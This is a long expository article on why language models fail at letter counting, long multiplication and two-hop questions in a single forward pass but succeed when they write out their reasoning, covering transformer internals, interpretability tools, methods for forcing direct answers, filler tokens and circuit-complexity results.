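# Language model failures that written reasoning solves and a single forward pass does not

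## Forward passes, written steps and the tools for studying them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Such models now count letters, multiply long numbers and combine facts reliably when they write out their working first, but the same models often make mistakes when they have to answer immediately. This difference comes from the way the networks run, and researchers have used it to study what happens inside them.

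### How a model produces one token

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the network receives it. Tokens are entries in a fixed vocabulary and are often several letters long, so the network never receives letters or words as such. The cuts fall in different places for different models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool of that name, gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whose tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes only with vectors from then on.

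Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design that passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately.

Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes something and adds it, so that after any layer

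vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It carries information between layers but does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every layer above unless one of them cancels it out. The stream at each position is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

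The same paper shows what the layers contribute by considering a transformer with none. This model goes straight from a token's vector to a prediction. Because no information moves between positions, it can predict the next token only from the current one. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but any prediction that depends on the rest of the sentence needs layers.

In a forward pass on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", all the tokens enter the bottom of the stack at once. As the vectors pass through the layers, those at the positions of "Colosseum" pick up what the network has learned about the building, and attention at certain layers moves the relevant part to the final position, "of". *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting such runs, reports observing this transfer directly. After the top layer, the unembedding completes the forward pass by turning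 the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. "Rome" gets the highest probability.

The surrounding software then picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts a new pass on the longer text, in which "Rome" enters at the bottom just as if the user had typed it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

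S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>),

where S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k new tokens, M is one run of the model and ⊕ means "append". Nothing else in the formula carries over from one pass to the next. In practice most systems do store some intermediate vectors (the "KV cache") to save time, but the cache holds only what the model would recompute, identically, from the text.

### What writing a token changes

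Inside this loop, information can travel up the stack of layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but not down the stack. If an 80-layer model forms an intermediate result in layer 60, the twenty layers above can use it, but layers 1 to 60 cannot, either at this position or at any later one.

When the model writes a result down, the written token starts again at the first layer, and all 80 layers can process it. The argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) centres on written text being the only route by which information in a transformer gets from later layers back to earlier ones. The route is narrow, because each written token reduces a vector of several thousand numbers to a single choice from the vocabulary.

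Levy and colleagues compare a model reasoning in writing to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can add one word to the board before each reset. The person might do several sums in those ten seconds and write down only the result, so the board lets the work continue without recording all of it. They also object to the word "scratchpad", because a human scratchpad supplements memory, whereas the text is the only memory the model keeps from one pass to the next.

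Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much sequential computation a model can do between one written token and the next. They count the elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, along the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they put an upper bound on that chain of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore raises the bound by only 20 operations. A longer prompt gives the model far more to process in parallel but almost no extra sequential computation. Writing a longer answer does add sequential computation, because each new token begins another chain that can build on the previous one.

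The number of layers has not changed much either. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and find that among open models this measure mostly follows the layer count and has grown slowly in recent years. A "looped" transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once, which amounts to having more layers, though still a finite number. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI reportedly uses this technique in its Astra model, though the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), a research design, feeds internal vectors as well as tokens from each step into the next, so it is an exception to the rule that only text returns to the first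 layer.

### Three tasks, with and without the working

Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought, or written steps. At first they obtained it by adding worked examples or an instruction such as "let's think step by step" to the prompt. Developers now also train models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought whatever the question. A direct answer has no written steps before it. Researchers can request one in the prompt or force one by writing the start of the answer for the model.

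The first task is to count the r's in "strawberry". The network receives the word as one or a few tokens, which are vocabulary entries with no visible letters. To answer directly, the model has to use whatever it has learned about how those tokens are spelled and finish counting before it produces the number. When it reasons in writing, the model spells out the word and keeps a running count: s, t, r (one), a, w, b, e, r (two), r (three), y. The letters are now in the text, and each step only has to produce the next letter and add one to the count if that letter is an r. The model can then copy the last number as its answer.

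For multiplication, take 1234 × 5678. The working splits the second number and multiplies piece by piece:

- 1234 × 5000 = 6,170,000
- 1234 × 600 = 740,400
- 1234 × 70 = 86,380
- 1234 × 8 = 9,872

It then adds these in turn, getting 6,910,400, then 6,996,780, then 7,006,652. The total begins with a 6 until the smallest of the four products is added. A model that answers directly writes from left to right, so it must write the leading 7 first, even though that 7 depends on a carry that starts among the last digits. A seven-digit answer may well take several tokens, and so several passes, but the extra passes happen after the first digit has been written.

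The third task asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". It requires two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. This is called a two-hop question, and the unstated middle item, here Lennon, is the bridge entity. To answer directly, the model has to identify the bridge entity in an early enough layer for later layers to retrieve the spouse. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this implicit reasoning in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning; it is also commonly called latent reasoning. The written version states the two facts in two short sentences. Once the first sentence is written, the second hop is an ordinary question about a named person, and the model starts on it from layer one.

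The obstacle differs from task to task. The tokenizer hides the letters, the digits of the product depend on one another, and the model has to recall the two facts in the right order. Writing helps with all three by turning an internal result into input.

### Looking inside a pass

A model's outputs alone cannot show why a direct answer fails. The network might never compute the intermediate result, compute it too late, or compute it and then not use it. Researchers can try to tell these cases apart with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network. Elhage and colleagues liken it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. The results can be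 odd. For example, researchers found that one small transformer did addition that wraps around, as the hours do on a clock, by using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves.

A probe, one of the field's basic tools, is a small classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from a model's activations, the vectors inside it. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) uses probes to study models that miscount the items in a list. For 520 prompts, it records the residual stream at the position where the answer is due, then fits a regression at each layer to predict the true count. If the regression predicts well on lists it was not trained on, the count is recoverable from that layer, even when the model's answer is wrong. But a probe can score well on information that the model never uses, and may extract it in a way unrelated to the model's own computation,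 as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns. The list-counting study therefore adds controls, including a matched probe trained on the number the model actually gave.

The logit lens applies the unembedding, which normally runs only after the top layer, to the vectors at lower layers, so that each layer's state can be read as a ranking of tokens. It needs no training. Lincroft and colleagues show it on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the state at "Tower" in layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Applying the lens to every layer gives a history of how an answer develops, but a rough one, because a token that leads in layer 10 may be gone by the end and the model may rely on information that doesn't resemble any token. The middle layers also may not encode information in the form the unembedding expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from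 Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the method failed to give plausible readings on two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed a version that learns a correction for each layer. If a result doesn't appear in the plain logit lens, that is therefore only weak evidence that the layer's state lacks it.

Both of these tools only read activations, while activation patching changes one and checks the effect on the model's answer. It takes three forward passes. The first runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The second runs "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one activation, at one layer and one position, with the matching one from the first pass. If the answer switches to "Paris", that activation was enough to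 cause the switch. If the answer stays "Rome", the difference between the two prompts lies elsewhere or in more than that one place. Researchers usually repeat the swap across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

This is the strongest evidence of the three because it concerns cause, but a successful patch shows only what is sufficient in one context, and the model may have other ways of reaching the same answer. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to computer code, cautions that the results depend on which prompts the researcher pairs, how much of the network each patch replaces and how the researcher scores the output.

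Simple failures attracted researchers with these tools because the tasks are easy to test and suit the tools. Anyone can check how many r's a word has, and a researcher can generate thousands of similar questions, rerun them on another model and clearly mark each answer right or wrong. In a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students, Lincroft and colleagues found that the logit lens works best when a single predictable token follows the prompt, and answers such as "three" or "Yoko" come close to that. Patching requires two prompts that differ in one respect, which researchers can create for these tasks by changing a letter, a digit or a song title.

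*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) used probes and the logit lens on models that miscount repetitions of a token, and traced one such error to a single MLP block that overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong one. The wrong answer alone would have suggested that the model could not count. The internal analysis rests on one prompt per condition, so how far it generalises is uncertain.

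All of this describes a model that gets the answer wrong, or at least gets it without written reasoning. When a model spells out "strawberry" and reaches three, the work is spread over a dozen or more passes, joined by the text it generates. A researcher can probe or patch any one of those passes and learn something about it, but no single pass contains the whole count. Levy and colleagues therefore call for interpretability methods that follow a computation across many passes. It is unclear how much a study of one pass can explain when the successful computation runs through generated text.

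## What counts as an answer without written reasoning

Claims about what a model can do without written reasoning require answers produced without any. Such answers can be difficult to get because models often write out their working even when the prompt forbids it, and some providers run reasoning that the user never sees.

### A definition and some hard cases

An answer is direct if the model has generated no part of the solution before the first token of the answer. This rules out written steps in the reply, reasoning in a hidden channel and results from a tool, because the model reads all of these back as input. The definition allows an empty lead-in such as "The answer is", and text that a researcher inserts, as long as the inserted text contains no information about the solution.

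A long answer takes several forward passes. The product of 5678 and 4321, 24534638, takes three if the tokenizer groups digits in threes and eight if it keeps them separate. Each pass after the first can use the digits already written. The answer is still direct, because every token is part of it and none is an intermediate result, but only the first token comes from a single pass. To test what one pass can do, a researcher should score only that token or ask questions with one-token answers, such as how many r's are in "strawberry".

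A model may also reason inside what looks like a plain answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate the final answer from any readable text before it, and count that text as reasoning only if it includes a step such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. If the question is 42 + 79, a reply that begins "40 + 70 = 110" contains reasoning, but "Let me think about this. The answer should be 121" does not, although it is longer and mentions thinking. Neither the length of a reply nor the absence of a labelled thinking block therefore reliably shows whether the model reasoned in writing. A language model applies the rule without seeing the final answer or which model wrote the reply, and its labels matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

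Tools can also do the computation for a model. If a model sends 5678 × 4321 to a calculator, it only has to copy the product that comes back. In a less obvious case, *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) let models that accept both images and text draw numbered tags on a picture while counting the objects in it. On photographs of crowded scenes, the software secretly removed one tag after the model's first round of tagging. The final count from Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the number of tags it could then see in 84% of runs, so the model was mostly reading its answer off the picture. A model can also reason inside a tool. With its thinking mode off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 worked on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by repeatedly writing long comments in its Python tool and having the program print something trivial. Getting direct answers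 therefore requires removing the tools.

### Asking for a direct answer

The obvious way to get a direct answer is to ask for one in the prompt, which gives a requested answer. Many models also have a switch that turns off thinking mode, and using it together with the instruction might seem to be enough.

Turning thinking off and telling a model to answer directly are not enough to prevent written reasoning on open-ended questions. Lei and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking turned off or, for one model, set to its minimum. On two sets of mathematics questions that required the model to produce a value, visible reasoning appeared in 99.7% of replies. When the prompt also told the models to answer directly without any reasoning, visible reasoning still appeared in 62% of replies, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points in the models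 whose thinking was fully off. On yes/no questions, the same instruction cut visible reasoning from 5% of replies to almost nothing, and accuracy hardly changed.

Harder questions might explain this difference, so Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the same mathematics questions in three formats, with thinking off. Bare answers made up 10.5% of its replies to the original multiple-choice questions, 62.5% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and 0% when the model had to produce the value itself. Researchers can therefore get direct answers more easily by asking yes/no questions, but checking a proposed answer may be easier than working one out.

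### Forcing one

Evaluators can instead write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model continue from there. They call this prefilling, and it leaves no natural place for written reasoning. If they also cut the reply off after a few tokens, the result is a forced answer.

Lei and colleagues prefilled "The answer is" and the opening of an answer box, without a tight cap on length, and scored whatever the model put in the box. Across four models, accuracy on the open-ended questions was 83.8% with the thinking switch off and 32.8% with the prefill. Some of the models wrote their reasoning inside the box, and others answered first and revised afterwards.

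Lost reasoning apparently explains only part of that fall. On the yes/no questions, models scored about nine points lower with prefilling than with the strict instruction, which already left them almost no visible reasoning. Starting a model's reply for it can apparently disturb the answer in other ways. A wrong forced answer is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it looks, though a correct one is good evidence that the model didn't need written steps.

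### How much the choice matters

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured what difference the two methods make. Researchers usually report the benefit of written steps as a gain:

gain = accuracy with written steps − accuracy of direct answers.

If the supposedly direct answers contain reasoning, the measured gain from written reasoning will be too small. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to keep reasoning out of the direct answers.

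Their November 2026 study put every question to 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, under three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the third, the evaluators began the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language). Each condition used 24 prompt templates drawn at random, some more than once, so that no single wording decided the result.

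One MATH-500 question involved dividing 10 by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, a Qwen3 model used 84 tokens and explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. When it was forced to answer, it put "10 × 3/2" in the box, which was wrong. Even 16 tokens seem to be enough to start a calculation.

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds those 16 tokens. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on each of the mathematics sets and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but on GSM8K the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. A long answer may contain no reasoning, so a language model judged a sample of 2,525 requested answers. At most 1% of the short answers contained a step towards the answer. Among the long answers, 63% contained such a step on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added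 text, for example by restating the question.

The long answers also scored closer to answers with written steps than to forced answers. On the same MATH-500 questions, long answers were correct 38.0% of the time, answers with written steps 46.9%, and forced answers 17.7%. Models were more likely to answer at length when a question was hard, so they got this hidden help on the questions where it made the most difference.

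The wording of the request also had a large effect. With no instruction about working, nearly every GSM8K answer was long. When the prompt added "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Accuracy with forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings that Ariel and colleagues tried, which is a strong practical argument for forcing.

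The most striking case is Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that was run with its reasoning mode off. It was the most accurate of the 36 models in the wider study. On 398 MATH-500 questions, its accuracy with written steps was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers. Someone who saw only the 2.7-point gain might conclude that the model hardly needs to reason in writing.

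A short calculation accounts for most of the gap. Let C be accuracy with written steps, F forced accuracy and w the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers do as well as written reasoning and short ones as well as forced answers. Requested accuracy is then wC + (1 − w)F, and the gain measured against it is

C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F).

For Qwen4-Max, w was 0.79 and C − F was 16.0, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The correction worked less well on GSM8K and failed on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many correct answers in HotpotQA are long names, so length does not indicate reasoning there.

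Models differ so much in how often they reason unasked that their ranking by gain from written steps depends on whether direct answers are requested or forced. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order of about one pair of models in five. It also affected whether stronger models appeared to benefit more from writing. On MATH-500, each extra point of direct-answer accuracy went with about 1.07 points more gain when direct answers were forced, but only 0.03 points more when they were requested.

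Ariel and colleagues do not recommend one method for every purpose. A company that will ask its model for short answers should test it that way. Forcing an answer is the better way to measure what a model can do without written steps, although forcing can itself lower accuracy somewhat.

### Reasoning that the user cannot see

Both methods assume that the model has generated nothing but the visible reply, which is less and less true of commercial models. Ariel and colleagues, citing documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, report that the developers' current flagship models reason by default and no longer allow reasoning to be switched off. An evaluator can still ask such a model for just a number, but the model may generate hundreds of tokens of reasoning first.

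In an October 2026 study of visual counting, Jia and colleagues asked nine models how many dots or objects an image contained and told them to reply with a single number. Some models still generated hidden reasoning first, which they use as input just as they would visible reasoning. The providers do not show this reasoning, but they report how many tokens it took. The median per answer was 480 tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 482 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1,894 for xAI's Grok 4.20, while the Qwen models used none. For the Gemini and Grok models, the hidden reasoning grew with the number of dots, and Gemini 3.7 Flash used 3,146 tokens at 150 dots.

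Hidden reasoning can reverse the result of a comparison between bare answers and step-by-step ones. Jia and colleagues measure counting range as the largest number of dots up to which a model is exactly right at least 80% of the time. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the range was 150 dots when it replied with a bare number and only 80 when the prompt told it to think step by step. Written steps appear harmful here because the bare numbers also came after thousands of tokens of reasoning, and much of the visible reasoning was estimation rather than counting. In 24 of 30 step-by-step replies on images with 80 or more dots, the model divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates, which gave the exact total only 8 times. In the other 6 replies, it tallied the dots row by row and was right every time.

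Switching reasoning off, where the provider allowed it, gave a fairer measure of direct answering. GPT-5 mini's range fell from seven dots to two, and its accuracy fell by 9.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept its overall accuracy, but its range fell from seven dots to four. Gemini 3.7 Flash's reasoning could only be reduced to a minimal setting, so its results do not measure its performance in a single pass. An evaluation of direct answers from a commercial model should at least report the provider's count of reasoning tokens, because the answers are not direct unless that count is zero.

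### Filler tokens and repeated prompts

Researchers can also give a model more to process before it answers by adding filler tokens with no relevant content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. The model doesn't generate these tokens, so its answer still counts as direct.

Filler might help because it gives the model more positions to compute at. In principle, a model could use these positions to work on parts of the problem, then collect the results at the final position through attention. Like any longer prompt, filler allows more parallel computation but hardly any more sequential steps. How much it can help in theory depends on what a network with a fixed number of layers can compute.

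Models released before 2024 got no benefit from filler unless researchers trained them to use it. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained transformers to solve a narrow algorithmic task with dots in place of written steps. The architecture therefore allowed models to use filler, but ordinary training did not seem to teach them how.

Newer models can use filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools. The prompt gave ten example problems with bare answers and told the model to reply immediately with a number, and Greenblatt began the reply with "Answer:". Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems. It solved 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted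 before the answer, and also 51% when the problem was instead stated five times. The improvement is far too large to be chance, since each condition used the same problems.

The effect was larger on generated arithmetic, nested expressions with five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99. Accuracy on these varied a good deal from model to model:

| Model | Problem once, no filler | Problem ten times | Filler counting to 100 |
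|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |

The two weakest models in the table did not improve with either method. GPT-5.2 improved with repeats but not clearly with filler, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by more than twenty points with filler. Repeating the problem is the more dependable method. This may be because a transformer's attention reaches only backwards, so the model can use the whole problem when processing its first numbers only if they appear again in a second copy.

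The Claude results are also the most reliable, because Greenblatt could write the start of the reply only for Anthropic's models. For the other models, the prompt ended with "Answer:", so their answers count as requested answers. The ten examples probably limited reasoning that wasn't asked for. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved examples before their GSM8K questions, the share of long requested answers dropped from 43.7% to 4.0%.

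The wording of Greenblatt's filler prompt might explain these results. The prompt told the model that the extra tokens were there "to give you extra space to process the problem". Models are sensitive to phrasing, and this sentence might signal that a correct answer matters, in which case the filler itself would have no effect.

Describing the filler as a distraction, or removing it but keeping the encouraging sentence, would help separate the explanations. If the extra positions matter, the prompt should still help in the first case but not in the second. Greenblatt later varied the description for Opus 4.5, with filler counting to 300, and found that the wording made almost no difference as long as the filler was there. Other results also fit the view that the extra positions matter. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as counting, at 50% and 51%, and the repeated-problem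 prompt gave the same improvement without any sentence about extra space. Accuracy also rose gradually with the amount of filler, from 49.0% when counting to 30 to 51.5% when counting to 1,000, then fell to 50.2% at 3,000.

None of this fully excludes a cue, because the filler itself might put the model in a more careful mode. A more decisive test would be to block the attention that carries information from the filler positions to the answer. If the improvement disappeared, the model must have been using something it had computed there. Greenblatt lists interpretability work on the filler positions among the next steps.

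It is also unclear which tasks the extra positions help with. Greenblatt points out that the results are consistent with filler and repeats helping only with arithmetic, since most of the competition problems involve some arithmetic. Greenblatt also reports that repeats help with questions that chain two facts.

### How long a problem a model can answer directly

A model's percentage score on a particular set of problems is a poor measure of how hard a problem it can solve. Greenblatt therefore also measured difficulty by the time a person would need, following a method that the research group METR introduced in 2025. This involves fitting a curve of the model's success rate against human solving time, then finding the solving time at which the success rate is 50%.

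With each problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5's 50% point is at problems that take a strong high school student about 3.5 minutes. One problem in the three-to-four-minute band asks in how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, and the model correctly answered 105 (7 × 5 × 3). It gave a wrong answer to another, which asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem raises this time by a factor of about 1.3, so the 50% point would be a little under three minutes if the model saw each problem once. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, the model solved 90.6% of the whole set.

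The weak point is the human times, because Opus 4.5 estimated them. Greenblatt let the model reason and asked it how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, the second round of the main American high school math competition. The model's success rate fell smoothly as the estimated time rose, which suggests that the estimates contain real information. But it would fall in the same way if Opus 4.5 had rated the problems by how hard they were for Opus 4.5. Greenblatt also considers the estimates unreliable for problems that take less than half a minute.

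Memorised answers would also inflate the figure. Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of older, widely published competition problems correctly without written steps, regardless of difficulty, so Greenblatt excluded those sets. The remaining problems show no such pattern, though many of them were probably in the training data. The estimate is from December 2025 and describes one model of that time. Its "minutes" are best read as a rough scale of difficulty until someone times students on the same problems.

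## What a fixed number of layers can compute

A model can get a direct answer wrong for at least three reasons, which people writing about language models often fail to distinguish. The network may be unable to represent the solution, meaning that no choice of weights would make it answer correctly on every input. Suitable weights may exist that training does not find. Or the trained network may compute the right result but not use it in its answer.

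Each of these claims needs different evidence. To show that a network cannot represent a solution, researchers need a proof that covers every choice of weights. To show that training misses a solution, they must know that one exists and find that trained networks still fail. To show that a network does not use a result it has, they need tools such as probes and the logit lens, which revealed the model that overwrote a correct count with a wrong one. The best-known theorems about transformers concern only what a network can represent, so they cannot explain failures with other causes.

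### Circuits of fixed depth

These theorems compare a transformer to a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each read some bits and output one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

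TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the depth is the same for every input length n and the number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A single gate may read any number of inputs. Gates at the same level can all work at once, so sufficiently parallel hardware can solve a problem in TC⁰ in a fixed number of rounds.

A transformer resembles such a circuit because it has a fixed number of layers and its attention can read every earlier position at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the network's numerical precision is limited to a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. This is still enough to average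 over all positions and recover a count from the result.

With a constant number of bits of precision, the limit is tighter. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a transformer stays within AC⁰, the class that has no majority gates. AC⁰ circuits cannot compute whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Li and colleagues also point out a gap in the TC⁰ result. They leave open whether it holds for growing precision when floating-point numbers are rounded after every addition, as they are on real hardware.

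All these results describe what happens as inputs get longer. For any fixed input length, a large enough circuit can store a table of all the answers, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task*. So we cannot use a theorem about TC⁰ to determine whether a particular model can count the letters in a ten-letter word.

### Composing a long list of permutations

The standard example of a problem that seems to need more than fixed depth is finding the final order of five objects in a row, A B C D E, after a long list of instructions that each rearrange them. If the instructions are "swap the first two, move the first to the end, swap the first two", the row becomes B A C D E, then A C D E B, then C A D E B. Doing both swaps before the move gives B C D E A instead, so counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough.

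The obvious method applies the n instructions to the row one at a time. A faster method is possible because two successive rearrangements amount to a single rearrangement. A circuit can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 8 instructions take 3 rounds and 1,024 take 10. The number of rounds still grows, as log₂ n. Problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a number of rounds proportional to log n form the class NC¹.

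In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-object problem is as hard as any in NC¹, so a fixed-depth circuit for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. With four objects or fewer, the problem breaks into a few stages that require only counting, so it lies in TC⁰. The five-object problem lies outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. Complexity theorists generally assume they are, but He and colleagues still listed the question as open in September 2026. Any claim that a transformer cannot compose permutations in one pass depends on this assumption.

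Experiments with small transformers fit the theory. When Li and colleagues trained them to compose permutations without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Models that wrote the running result after each instruction solved the task, even with few layers. Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the running result at every position without reading it back. Those models still failed on long lists.

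An experiment by He and colleagues tested how many instructions for rearranging five objects a model can track in a single pass. Each instruction was one of the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. Without written steps, two-layer models tracked about the first 8 instructions, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110, whatever the length of the list. Each layer therefore handled several instructions, but the total was still limited. Models that wrote one running result per instruction were always right on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the level of guessing.

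Another task in the same experiments uses a different set of 60 operations, for which a fixed-depth circuit does exist. Four-layer models without written steps reached only 25% accuracy on lists of 128. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counts, which leaves four possibilities, and were guessing among those. He and colleagues conclude that training did not find the circuit.

### How much written steps add

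Written steps add depth, and Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what different numbers of them allow:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

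A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. A machine with 120 states, one for each ordering, can track five objects through a list of rearrangements, so about n written steps are enough for this task, where n is the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which log n steps would help.

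The proof by Li and colleagues shows how written steps make up for a fixed number of layers. To imitate a circuit with T gates, the transformer writes T tokens, one for the output of each gate. At each step, attention fetches the values of the next gate's two inputs and the MLP computes its output. That output then enters the first layer as a token, so the same layers can imitate a circuit of any depth. This works even with constant precision.

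A few written steps add little to what a fixed-depth circuit can compute. If each of T steps writes a 0 or a 1, there are 2<sup>T</sup> possible texts. When T = log₂ n, there are only n texts, so the circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every step follows from those before it.

Both sets of results rest on idealised models. To show what written steps make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, and they make small changes to the masking and normalisation. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length and store the circuit's wiring in the network's position encoding. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model trained on ordinary text will write the right steps.

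### Counting, multiplying and two lookups

All three tasks in this reference differ from the five-object problem. Counting and multiplication are among the problems that He and colleagues list as being in TC⁰, and two lookups need only a fixed number of layers.

A circuit can count without keeping a running total. If some of a majority gate's inputs are fixed at 0 or 1, the gate can test whether at least k of the remaining inputs are 1. A circuit can run this test for every k at once, and the count is the largest k that passes. Because the vocabulary is fixed, a network could count the r's in "strawberry" by looking up how many each token contains and adding the results.

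Fixed-depth circuits can also multiply, although multiplication looks more serial because a carry can travel through many digits. The last addition in 1234 × 5678 is 6,996,780 + 9,872, and its leading digit changes from 6 to 7 because of a carry from the thousands column. That column produces a carry because it holds 6 + 9, and the two columns to its left pass the carry on because each adds up to 9. A circuit can find all the carries by testing, for every column in parallel, whether any column to the right produces a carry and every column in between passes it on. Multiplying two n-digit numbers requires adding n shifted products rather than just two numbers, and TC⁰ circuits can do that at fixed depth as well.

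A two-hop question takes two lookups, and the second uses the result of the first. If each lookup needs a certain number of layers, the two need about twice as many, however long the prompt is. If the number of lookups in the chain grew with the prompt, a long enough prompt could require more layers than the model has.

The general theorems therefore do not explain why models fail at these tasks. They cover any fixed number of layers, so a particular model may still have too few layers, or too little width, to multiply long numbers. A transformer with constant precision also cannot count arbitrarily high. But neither limit is a reason to expect a model to miscount the r's in "strawberry". Whether training misses the solution or the model fails to use what it has computed is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from task to task.

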